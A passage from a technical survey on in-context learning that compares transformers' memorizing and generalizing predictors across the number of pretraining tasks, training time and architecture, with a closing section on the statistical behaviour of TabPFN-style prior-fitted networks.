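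Training also proceeded differently on the two sides of the threshold. With few tasks, the small network first approached ridge regression and then turned toward dMMSE. The time before this turn grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks slightly less than doubled it. With many tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended, even though the formula predicts an earlier turn. The pattern broke just above $2^{10}$ tasks, somewhat below the threshold from the data-doubling test, so the two measures agree only roughly on where the change happens. Both also depend on a learning rate that declined to zero by the end of training. Researchers dispute whether the network would eventually turn back toward dMMSE in a much longer run.

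Another possible explanation is that the network memorizes the training tasks but stores each task vector imprecisely. It would then give some weight to vectors near each training task, which would help with new tasks. Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing each of the M points in the prior with a small Gaussian, which gives the same kind of prior that Lin and Lee analyzed. They chose the Gaussian width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer still predicted new tasks better than this smoothed dMMSE. With fewer tasks, imprecise memory remains a possible explanation.

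They also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks. They mixed pairs of training vectors in varying proportions and rescaled each mixture to the pair's average length, because a plain average of two vectors would be unusually short. The halfway mixtures are the furthest from the training tasks.

| Training tasks | Transformer at the halfway points |
|---|---|
| $2^5$ | About as inaccurate as dMMSE |
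| $2^{10}$ | Better than dMMSE, worse than ridge regression |
| $2^{15}$ | As accurate as ridge regression |

dMMSE failed at the halfway points for all three numbers of tasks. So with the largest number of tasks, the network's accuracy on new tasks does not come from those tasks happening to be close to training tasks.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rose only slowly with the number of features. In a larger transformer with 12 layers, it was about $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 features, $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, doubling each time the number of features doubled. Raventós and colleagues kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant across these tests and put twice as many examples in each context as there were features. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of features, and dMMSE would need a list that covers a good part of it to match ridge regression.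 With $2^{20}$ tasks, the largest list in the study, dMMSE moved steadily further from ridge regression as the number of features grew, while the transformer stayed close to it throughout.

Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold. But networks with more weight decay were less accurate, ending up further from ridge regression even when they had plenty of tasks. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, as one would expect if a larger network can memorize more tasks. Making the eight-layer network wider had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suspect that the eight-layer network is already past the size at which capacity matters, and that some implicit bias in ordinary training has a similar effect to weight decay when none is applied.

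Increasing M within a fixed budget also reduces the data for each task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects. In its main experiment, a group of rare tasks shares a tenth of the training data, so doubling their number halves the data for each. Networks stopped retrieving the rare tasks from memory once their number passed a threshold, which rose from about $2^5$ to $2^{8.6}$ as network width grew from 32 to 512. But when every rare task kept the same share of the data, the network continued to retrieve them at every number tested, up to $2^8$.

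This suggests that the amount of data per task drives the change and that capacity shifts the point at which it happens. The result is consistent with the threshold in regression, because 256 tasks is far below $2^{14}$, and Raventós and colleagues also found that more data per task favored memorization below the threshold. However, it makes it seem less likely that the threshold depends on M alone.

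### What "non-Bayesian" means here

In the title of the 2023 paper, "non-Bayesian" means that beyond the threshold, the network's predictions are not optimal for the M tasks it trained on. They are close to optimal for the distribution those tasks came from. Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor, since it gives the exact posterior mean when the prior is a standard normal distribution. One could equally describe such a network as Bayesian, with the full task distribution as its prior instead of the M tasks sampled from it.

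A variation on the experiment gives some evidence that ridge regression is not merely the transformer's default. Raventós and colleagues drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Ridge regression is not optimal for these tasks, and they used a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of them as the reference. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and beyond it more training on the same list improved predictions on new Laplace tasks. The network apparently learned something about the shape of the source distribution from a finite sample.

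The training data can't be the whole reason. Any list of 32,768 vectors could have come from many different distributions, including one that contains only those vectors, and predictions based on that one minimize the loss. Something in the architecture or the optimizer must favor the smooth distribution from which the list was drawn. This departure is more surprising than the fallback to nearest neighbors in the previous section, because that fallback occurred on datasets that pretraining almost never produces. In the regression experiments, the network departs from the optimal prediction on the kind of sequences it is trained on at every step.

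Raventós and colleagues found further evidence in the weights. They trained pairs of small networks from the same starting weights, one on $M$ tasks and the other on a new task for every sequence, and then averaged each pair's weights. Averaging usually ruins performance unless the two networks have settled into the same region of solutions. The averaged network had almost the same training loss as the two originals when $M$ was about $2^{13}$ or more, and a much higher loss when $M$ was smaller.

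All these comparisons are between single-number predictions. Aswadi and colleagues showed that different priors can produce the same mean, so agreement with ridge regression does not establish that the network has anything like a Gaussian posterior over tasks.

### A threshold that can be derived

For a much simpler network, theorists can calculate where memorization ends. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analyzed a single attention layer without the usual softmax normalization and without feed-forward layers. Apart from a small extra term, its prediction is

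$$\hat y = x^\top\, \Gamma\, \Big(\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of context examples, and $\Gamma$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that contains the trained weights. The features have variance $1/d$, so the bracket is a noisy estimate of the task vector. All the network can learn in pretraining is a matrix by which to multiply this estimate.

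Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, give an approximate form for that matrix. When the number of training sequences exceeds $d^2$, it is

$$\Gamma \approx R\,(R + sI)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i w_i^\top, \qquad s = \frac{d\,(1+\sigma^2)}{n}.$$

This holds for tasks from a standard normal distribution. The matrix $R$ measures how much the training tasks vary in each direction. If their average squared component along a direction is $r$, the network multiplies the estimate in that direction by $r/(r+s)$. The estimate barely changes in directions where the training tasks vary a lot, and becomes zero in directions where they don't vary at all.

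The threshold follows from counting directions. Four task vectors in eight dimensions span only four directions, so the other four have $r = 0$, and the network's estimate omits any part of a new task that lies in them. On average, the omitted part is half of the new task's squared length. In general the lost share is $1 - M/d$, which reaches zero at $M = d$. Lu and colleagues measure generalization by the gap between a network's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. In the limit of long contexts and abundant data, they find that this gap shrinks in proportion to $1 - M/d$ and vanishes once $M$ exceeds $d$. For dMMSE, closing the gap takes a number of tasks exponential in $d$. Parts of their derivation are heuristic, but simulations with around 100 features closely match the curves.

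For eight features, the threshold is 8 tasks in theory and between 16,384 and 32,768 in the experiments. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the number of features, but the experimental one is more than 2,000 times larger.

Part of the difference comes from what the network can memorize. The linear network stores only $R$, a summary of how the tasks vary, and cannot store the individual task vectors or compute the exponential weights in dMMSE. This limit is why it moves away from memorization early. An eight-layer transformer can store many task vectors, so something other than limited capacity must keep it from following dMMSE.

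Raventós and colleagues also define their threshold differently, as the point where the effect of additional data changes, while Lu and colleagues look for the point where the gap between new and training tasks closes. The nearest equivalent to Lu and colleagues' threshold in the regression experiments is the departure from dMMSE at about $2^6$ tasks, eight times the number of features.

Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers, with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, on 20, 40 and 80 features. The gap nearly closed when there were slightly fewer tasks than features, and the researchers suggest that the more powerful architecture may need fewer tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding that greater capacity raises the threshold, but the amount of data may explain the difference. Near the transition, these networks had between 200 and 800 sequences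 per task, compared with about 7,800 in a standard run of the 2023 experiments at $2^{14}$ tasks. More data per task favors memorization below the threshold, so these networks may have had too little data to memorize the tasks. They also made thousands of passes over a fixed set of sequences, while Raventós and colleagues generated new sequences at every step.

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, extend the theory to a nonlinear rule, in which the label is a fixed curved function of $w^\top x$ plus noise. They compare a network that applies a fixed transformation to the features before attention with one that learns a nonlinear function to apply after attention. When the list of tasks is short and the training data are plentiful, the first network can reach a lower error on the training tasks. The second usually needs fewer training sequences to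 reach a low error. How well a network memorizes therefore depends on where the nonlinearity is, even with the same tasks and attention layer. They derive their formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and check them against simulations.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses linear attention and linear regression, but defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks lie in. This definition is closer to how widely the tasks spread than to how many there are. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the course of training exactly for a similar linear network. In their model every training sequence has its own task, so M and the amount of data can't vary independently.

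### Networks that never see a task twice

TabPFN's program also draws a new task for every dataset, so M equals the number of pretraining datasets, about 130 million for the second version. In the regression experiments, networks trained on $2^{15}$ tasks did not match dMMSE even with 3,900 sequences per task, and memorizing tasks would help far less with only one dataset for each. Raventós and colleagues also trained networks with a new vector for every sequence, which is the equivalent case. Those networks moved closer to ridge regression throughout training, and networks trained on a list of more tasks than the threshold behaved much like them.

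For a PFN, the relevant prior is the one its program samples from, so the accounts in this section and the previous one predict the same output. The 2023 result is therefore not evidence that a PFN departs from the posterior of its own prior, although the word "non-Bayesian" may suggest otherwise.

The experiments of Müller, Hollmann and Hutter in the previous section are an intermediate case, because their priors were large but finite sets of functions. But each step, wave or line in those sets has only one to three parameters, so a large set leaves few gaps in the space of possible functions. The memorizing and generalizing predictors should therefore make nearly the same predictions, and the experiments could not have shown which of the two the network was closer to.

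Part of the finding does apply to PFNs. The proof that a PFN matches its posterior assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, but the regression networks settled away from that minimum on data that appeared constantly in training. A PFN's program may also reuse parts of tasks even if it never repeats a whole task. For example, if it always took the functions in its causal graphs from the same short list, the network would train on each function millions of times. The network could then learn to predict as if only those functions were possible, much as a regression network trained on few tasks does with its task vectors.

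The 2023 experiments don't show how well a network predicts tasks from regions that the source distribution leaves out, which is the main question for a PFN. The new tasks came from the same standard normal distribution as the training list, and the tasks between training vectors had ordinary lengths for that distribution. Good predictions on both kinds of task show only that a network can fill in the gaps in its training sample.

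Letey and colleagues study the linear network when the test tasks vary in different directions from the training tasks. They split the error into two parts. One depends on the test tasks only through their overall size, and the other measures how badly the two sets of directions match. The second part is large when the test tasks lie mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little. Training on more distinct tasks lowers the error when training and test tasks vary in the same way, but can raise it when the match is poor.

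Training on the test distribution is not always best. With a short list, the linear network did better when the training tasks concentrated on fewer directions than the test tasks, because it then learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. In a two-layer softmax transformer with 20 features, the mismatch term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions. Calculating this term requires every task to be a vector with a known covariance. TabPFN's prior over causal graphs and random neural networks can't be described this way, so the effect of a mismatch has to be measured by experiment.

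## The view that two predictors compete during training

A transformer trained on a fixed list of M regression tasks ends up close to the memorizing predictor (dMMSE) when M is small and close to the generalizing predictor (ridge regression) when M is large. A third account explains both outcomes by a single process, in which the network's output is a blend of the two predictors for almost all of training and the proportions gradually shift. On this account, ridge regression dominates early because it is simpler, but the share of dMMSE grows because it has lower loss on the training tasks. A network's accuracy on new tasks would then depend on when training stopped as well as on M, and the network could lose that accuracy with more training.

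### Toward ridge regression and away again

The account grew out of a 2023 paper by Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal that compared transformers with exact Bayesian predictors. They noticed that at moderate values of M, a network's error on new tasks can fall during training and then rise again. The four-layer network of Raventós and colleagues showed a similar pattern. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) credits Panwar and colleagues with the observation and examines it in detail.

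Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression tasks with eight features and 16 examples per sequence. Each run lasted 150,000 steps and used about 154 million sequences. The networks trained on lists of tasks of different lengths, and each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Every network had therefore trained on the first task, so they could compare all the networks on it.

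| Training tasks (M) | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | To dMMSE, with a slight detour toward ridge regression |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression, then to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Toward ridge regression, then part of the way to dMMSE |
| 362 and more | To ridge regression, with no visible departure |

The error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, at step 14,700 with 128 and at step 29,700 with 256. Researchers call this temporary ability to handle new tasks transient generalization.

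The networks' behavior on a training task changed at the same time. Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at about 2,200 points in training, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The second direction largely separated dMMSE from ridge regression, although the analysis included neither predictor. Along this direction, the paths of the networks with moderate M bent toward ridge regression before they ended at dMMSE. The same analysis can produce bends from a random walk, so Carroll and colleagues trust this one only because it coincides with the low point of the error on new tasks. Predictions made after two to four examples contributed most to the bend. That is too few examples to determine eight coefficients, and the two predictors differ a lot at this stage.

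### A weighted average

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the idea of a competition into a formula. For a context and query $s$, they write the network's output as

$$h(s) = p\,h_{\text{mem}}(s) + (1-p)\,h_{\text{gen}}(s),$$

where $h_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorizing predictor, $h_{\text{gen}}$ is the generalizing predictor and $p$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with two training slopes, dMMSE estimated a slope of 1 from the context and ridge regression estimated 0.38. A network with $p = 0.25$ would predict as if the slope were 0.53.

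The weight depends on the number of training steps $N$ and on M through the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}.$$

The loss gap $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. It is positive when the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, and it shrinks as the number of training tasks M grows, because a larger set of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it was drawn from.

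The factor $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the effective amount of training, where the constant $\gamma$ sets the scale. A learner that used every sequence fully would gather evidence in proportion to $N$. But neural networks improve more slowly as training continues, and their loss typically falls toward its final value as a power of training time, $A/N^\alpha$. Adding up these shrinking gains gives a total that grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a network needs four times as many steps to double its evidence.

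The last term, the complexity gap, stands for $\ln 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta)$, where $K$ is the length of each predictor's description. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so its description grows with M, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same length. The exponent $\beta$ controls how heavily the network penalizes long descriptions.

At the start of training the first term is close to zero, so the complexity gap decides and the generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. The first term then grows while the second stays fixed. The two are equal, and $p$ is one half, after

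$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. A longer list of tasks raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, and the exponent magnifies both effects. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the bracket quadruples the time to the switch.

### Three kinds of task and three fitted numbers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings, each with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. One is linear regression. In another, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of colored balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color in the context, while the memorizing predictor works out which of the urns seen in training the balls probably came from.

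In the third setting, each context consists of items with binary labels, and the query is a noisy copy of one of them. The generalizing predictor takes the label from the most similar items in the context. The memorizing predictor looks up the label in a stored list of M items, without using the context.

They varied the number of dimensions, the context length and the network's width, which gave 72 combinations with 11 training runs each. For each combination they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the pairs of M and training length and keeping the rest for validation. In linear regression, the formula's predictions matched the networks' outputs with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97. The mean rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97, and the mean agreement in classification was 0.92. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both essential, because without $\alpha$ the formula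 predicted memorization much too early, and without $\beta$ it penalized complexity far too strongly.

The formula fits closely with only three numbers per combination. But the validation points come from the same grid of conditions as the fitted ones, so the test is better evidence about interpolation than about longer runs. Wurgaft and colleagues also leave out the earliest part of training, when a network hasn't yet come close to either predictor, and they fit the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. Whether the same $p$ describes the network's output on a new task remains untested.

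Wider networks memorized more. As the feed-forward layers grew from 32 to 512 units, the boundary between the two kinds of behavior moved to larger M, and the fitted $\beta$ fell. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalize complexity less. Raventós and colleagues saw this effect of width only in their smaller network.

### Measuring simplicity

The formula needs a number for each predictor's complexity. In theory this is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, which no algorithm can find in general. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore estimated it. They combined each predictor's Python code with any stored tasks, compressed the two together using four compression programs, and used the smallest compressed size.

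The size of a predictor's compressed code is only a rough guide to how simple that predictor is for a transformer. In three classification conditions with 16 dimensions, the networks memorized short lists much more readily than the formula predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to restore the fit.

Carroll and colleagues measure complexity in the network's weights. Their theory comes from Bayesian statistics and treats training as if it computed a posterior over weights. After $n$ training samples, the log-odds in favor of weights that memorize are approximately

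$$\log\frac{P_n(\text{mem})}{P_n(\text{gen})} \approx n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the loss gap and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in the local learning coefficient. This coefficient acts as a count of effective parameters. To estimate it, they let the weights wander at random near their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many changes to the weights leave the network's predictions almost as good, so the solution doesn't require precise settings and counts as simple.

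Both terms grow with $n$, but the loss term grows faster. If the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 50 higher, the odds favor the generalizing solution until about 54,500 samples and the memorizing one after that. A coefficient gap of 100 would move the switch to about 117,000 samples.

The measured coefficients partly support this. Among networks that ended at dMMSE, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks, M, and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the M where the detour first appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, it leveled off, which may mean that these networks implement dMMSE incompletely. Carroll and colleagues could estimate the coefficient only for solutions that some network had reached, and no network reached dMMSE at large M. Their explanation of the threshold therefore depends on an extrapolation, that memorizing a long list is much more complex.

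### Separate circuits and a race between them

A close fit to a weighted average doesn't prove that the network contains two separate predictors. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied two-layer transformers trained on a list of Markov chains, random processes in which each of ten states has its own probabilities for the next state. They replaced individual connections with their average values and measured how much the output changed.

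Gibson and colleagues found that the network uses different circuits to generalize and to memorize. To generalize, it finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and uses the states that followed them to predict the next one. To memorize, it averages features of neighboring pairs of states into one vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns this vector into that chain's probabilities. When they took the vector from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence of another, the network predicted according to the first chain's rules.

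They also changed how fast each circuit develops. In their standard setup, networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorization, and those trained on more chains generalized first. Slowing the generalizing circuit's development roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold.

The slowed-down networks had the same architecture and data, so the complexity and loss of both solutions were unchanged, but the boundary still moved. The early lead of the generalizing predictor must therefore depend partly on which circuit forms first. A formula based on loss and complexity can fit such effects by adjusting its constants, but it doesn't explain them.

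### Does good performance on new tasks last?

In the 2023 experiments by Raventós and colleagues, networks above the task diversity threshold came closer to ridge regression the more they trained. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that this would continue indefinitely. In regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks behaved like ridge regression throughout 100,000 training steps. Their distance to ridge regression shrank, as Raventós and colleagues would predict, but their distance to dMMSE shrank faster.

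A network's distances from ridge regression and dMMSE can both shrink during training because a half-trained network also makes errors that resemble neither predictor. Suppose the squared distance between ridge regression and dMMSE is 1. If a network has weight $p$ on dMMSE and an unrelated squared error $e^2$, its squared distance is $p^2 + e^2$ from ridge regression and $(1-p)^2 + e^2$ from dMMSE.

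| | Weight on dMMSE | Unrelated error | Distance to ridge | Distance to dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The network in this invented example has doubled its weight on dMMSE while its distance to ridge regression has almost halved. Wurgaft and colleagues track a relative distance, which is the difference between the two distances divided by the distance between the predictors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With squared error, it equals $p$ regardless of the unrelated error. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible, but their forecasts conflict, because the unrelated error can't fall below zero and a dMMSE weight that keeps rising must eventually move the network away from ridge regression. With 64 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues saw the distance to ridge regression reach a minimum and then grow. They think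 this would probably happen at every M they tested.

Their evidence for large M is weaker than the word "refutation" in their appendix title suggests. The regression runs used a tenth as many sequences as a standard 2023 run, and their largest list had 4,096 tasks, well below the threshold of at least 16,384 in the eight-layer network. Some of their networks also stopped drifting before they reached the memorizing predictor. Gradually decreasing the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate first rose over 500 steps but failed when it rose over 5,000.

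Carroll and colleagues' results also hint faintly at drift. With 512 and 724 tasks, both above their threshold, the error on new tasks was lowest at steps 34,400 and 39,900, long before training ended at step 150,000. The error may have risen slightly afterward, or the curve may have been flat and noisy. With 1,024 or more tasks, the error was lowest at or near the end of training.

How the time to the switch grows with M is also in dispute, partly because the studies time different events.

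| Study | Event | Growth with M |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, regression | Network turns away from ridge regression | About $M^{0.47}$ |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | Error on new tasks is lowest | Slightly slower than linear from 16 to 256 tasks |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, urns | Network is halfway between the predictors | Faster than linear |
| Gibson and colleagues, Markov chains | Training loss drops below the generalizing predictor's | Becomes infinite near 7,000 tasks |

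The first two rows show when the turn starts, and the other two show how quickly it progresses. A network could begin to turn fairly soon but take a very long time to finish. The urn results also cover few long lists. Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 to observe the switch, and both switches came later than their formula predicted.

### A limit to memorization, or only a delay

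Gibson and colleagues give the strongest evidence that the generalizing predictor can win permanently. They measured how long after learning to generalize the network's training loss fell below the generalizing predictor's, which requires some memorization. This time grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - M)^{-2}$, where M is the number of chains. By this formula, it is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 36 times as long for 6,000. It becomes infinite at 7,000, beyond which the network would never memorize. As a check, they estimated the fraction of chains each network would eventually memorize. This fraction fell steadily as M grew, and a straight line through it reaches zero at about 5,000.

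Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to the network's capacity. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, the critical number of chains grew almost exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, as long as the vector was too small to hold all the transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut the critical number to a tenth of its previous value. The limit of 7,000 therefore applies to one small architecture, and a larger network should have a higher limit. Both estimates are also extrapolations from runs in which the loss was still falling, and Gibson and colleagues accept that longer training might still lead to memorization.

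Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, approach the question from the data. They use the urn setting and calculate how many sequences an ideal learner needs before it can match the memorizing predictor. M urns with $V$ colors have $M(V-1)$ unknown proportions. For a large number $n$ of training sequences, each with $T$ balls, the ideal learner's average loss exceeds the memorizing predictor's by about

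$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2nT}.$$

The reasoning is that a context of reasonable length is enough to identify the urn it came from. The learner then has to estimate that urn's proportions from the roughly $nT/M$ training balls drawn from it, and estimating $V-1$ proportions from $m$ balls adds about $(V-1)/(2m)$ to the loss.

Learning to generalize requires much less data than memorizing. The generalizing predictor is essentially a linear map from the color counts to the next color's probabilities, with $V^2$ entries regardless of the number of urns, M. Performance on new urns therefore becomes good at a corpus size that doesn't depend on M and deteriorates at one proportional to M. Cagnetta and Christensen report that one-layer transformers followed both predictions with no fitted parameters. In one example with 32 colors and 512 urns, the loss on new urns fell toward its optimum as the corpus grew,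 then rose again. Memorizing can even make a network predict new urns worse than if it gave every color the same probability, as happened in training with 64 colors and only 32 urns.

In the urn calculation, an ideal learner with enough data ends up memorizing however large M is, and so should a network that is large enough and trained well enough. The calculation also suggests that the drift in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues is slow because of how the network learns, not because it lacks information. With 8 colors, 512 urns and 128 balls per sequence, the formula puts an ideal learner within 0.01 nats of the memorizing predictor after about 1,400 sequences, or 22 of their training steps. The formula is only approximate for so small a corpus, but 22 steps is a tiny fraction of a 10-million-step run.

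Good performance on new tasks may not be permanent, even when M is above a measured threshold. Transient generalization is well established for short lists. For long lists, existing experiments can't distinguish whether a network lacks the capacity to memorize or only needs more training to do so. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether networks lose flexibility late in training, when many of their internal weights may shrink to zero, but reach no firm conclusion.

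The program that generates TabPFN's pretraining tasks never reuses a task. In the urn formula, $n$ and $M$ would therefore grow together and cancel out, so longer pretraining would never close the window.

### An experiment that could decide

Longer training runs can't distinguish a network that will never memorize from one that would do so later. A more informative test would be to train a network to reproduce dMMSE's outputs for a task list longer than the threshold, then continue with ordinary training on the same tasks.

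If the network can't reproduce dMMSE closely enough to achieve a lower loss than ridge regression, its capacity is the limit. If it can, and continues to match dMMSE during ordinary training, then it could have memorized the training tasks, and the original run either stopped too early or got stuck. A drift back toward ridge regression would be the most surprising result, because it would show that training leads to the generalizing predictor even when the network starts with a better solution for the training tasks.

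Parallel runs with ordinary training should measure the weight on dMMSE separately from the unrelated error, across several network widths and learning-rate schedules. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the weight will rise along an S-shaped curve whose timing can be predicted from runs with shorter task lists. On the capacity explanation, the weight should stop rising above some critical M, and that M should be larger for larger networks. If Raventós and colleagues are right about permanence, the distance to ridge regression should keep falling for as long as training continues.

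### Optimal for which prior?

Wurgaft and colleagues object that the label "non-Bayesian" in the 2023 paper is based on only one prior, the list of M tasks. Their formula adds a second prior over predictors, which gives more weight to those with short descriptions. A learner with this prior and limited evidence should prefer ridge regression even where dMMSE would have the lower training loss. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and an inefficient use of data.

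Carroll and colleagues describe a network that never abandons ridge regression as an example of non-Bayesian pretraining, even if its predictions are optimal for the source distribution. A learner that followed the posterior over its weights would eventually abandon ridge regression for any finite M.

Almost any behavior is optimal under some prior, so calling a behavior optimal means little unless the prior is fixed in advance. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because the same three numbers have to account for many training conditions. But it needs the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ because the plain Bayesian version, with full use of the data and an unmodified complexity penalty, fits badly. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a compact law describes how networks behave than that training carries out Bayesian inference.

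The formula's weight $p$ depends on the amount of training and on M, but not on the context. A fully Bayesian learner that was unsure which of the two priors was right would update this weight as examples came in. In the two-slope example, the context of four examples is about eight times as probable under the bell-curve prior as under the two-slope prior. After 40 such examples, the factor is almost 500 billion. The Bayesian learner could therefore start with nearly all its weight on the memorizing predictor and still recognize an unfamiliar task within a few dozen examples.

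The networks show no sign of this. Those that Carroll and colleagues trained on up to 128 tasks ended up with roughly dMMSE's error on new tasks. Either their weight on ridge regression had become extremely small, or they did not update it from the context. If the weight is fixed, a network that is one-fifth of the way from ridge regression to dMMSE will make predictions one-fifth of the way between the two on every new task, no matter how clearly the context shows that the task is new.

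## The view that the network is a general learning procedure

After pretraining, a PFN is a fixed formula that turns a dataset and a query into a prediction. Statisticians study how the errors of such formulas change as the dataset grows, which they can do without reference to a prior. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) took this approach because the first TabPFN, pretrained on contexts of 1 to 1,023 examples, kept improving on larger ones. The training loss measures how well the network approximates the posterior only at context sizes that occur in pretraining, so it does not explain this improvement.

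In Nagler's description, the network's weights are tuning parameters, like the number of neighbors in a nearest-neighbor method, and pretraining sets them to work well on average over the prior. A method tuned this way may also work on tasks outside the prior, depending on the structure of the formula it uses to make predictions.

### Bias and variance of a fixed formula

Suppose many contexts of $n$ examples come from a single task, in which the label $y$ has true probability $p_0(y \mid x)$ at the query $x$. For a context $D$, the error of the network's probability $q$ splits into two parts:

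$$q(y\mid x,D) - p_0(y\mid x) = \underbrace{q(y\mid x,D) - \mathbb{E}_D[q(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[q(y\mid x,D)] - p_0(y\mid x)}_{\text{bias}}$$

The variance part comes from the luck of the particular context. The bias is what remains after averaging over all contexts of that size.

More data can reduce a predictor's variance without reducing its bias. Suppose the feature is uniform between 0 and 1, the label is 1 with probability $x^2$, and the predictor returns the share of 1s among the examples within 0.3 of the query. At $x = 0.5$ the true probability is 0.25, but the average over the window is 0.28. With 100 examples the prediction typically varies by about 0.06 around 0.28, and with 10,000 by about 0.006. For the prediction to approach 0.25, the window has to shrink as the dataset grows.

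Nagler proves that if replacing one of the $n$ context examples changes the prediction by at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, the prediction stays within roughly $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ of its average, because $n$ independent influences add up like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. The variance therefore vanishes as $n$ grows if $\alpha > 1/2$. A transformer's attention layer meets the condition with $\alpha = 1$, because its weights over the context add up to one and, as long as the features and the network's parameters are bounded, no example can receive a weight larger than a constant divided by $n$. This holds for any bounded parameter values, so even an untrained network would give steady predictions, though they would be useless.

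The condition for the bias to vanish is stricter. If two tasks agree near the query and differ everywhere else, the right answer at the query is the same for both. A predictor that eventually gets both right must therefore, in the limit, give the same answer whichever task the distant labels come from. Nagler calls such a predictor local. This argument holds only for a rich set of tasks. If every task were a straight line, distant examples would help locate the line, and ignoring them would waste data.

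Attention favors examples that resemble the query, but not strongly enough to remove the influence of distant labels as the context grows. Suppose 1% of the context lies near the query and each nearby example has an attention score 3 points higher than each distant one. The softmax gives each nearby example $e^3$, or about 20, times as much weight, so together the nearby examples get 17% of the attention. That share is the same whether the context contains a thousand examples or a million.

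The bias can still fall for a while. Nagler compares a network with several attention heads to a set of fixed decision trees, weighted by how well each one fits the context. As the context grows, the weight shifts to the best trees and the network's bias approaches theirs. He expects this only at context sizes that pretraining includes.

Nagler tested these predictions on the released TabPFN with 500 simulated datasets, in which the probability of a label was a sine wave in the sum of five features. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$. The bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples, roughly the largest dataset size in pretraining. He then gave the network only the nearest neighbors of each query, and increased their number more slowly than the size of the dataset (his formula gives 60 neighbors for 10,000 examples). With this change the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 examples, though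 the variance was slightly higher.

### A large context from an unfamiliar task

The variance result does not depend on the prior. For any source of independent examples with bounded features, the network's predictions converge as the context grows, even if pretraining contained nothing similar. The limit depends on the network's weights and may be wrong.

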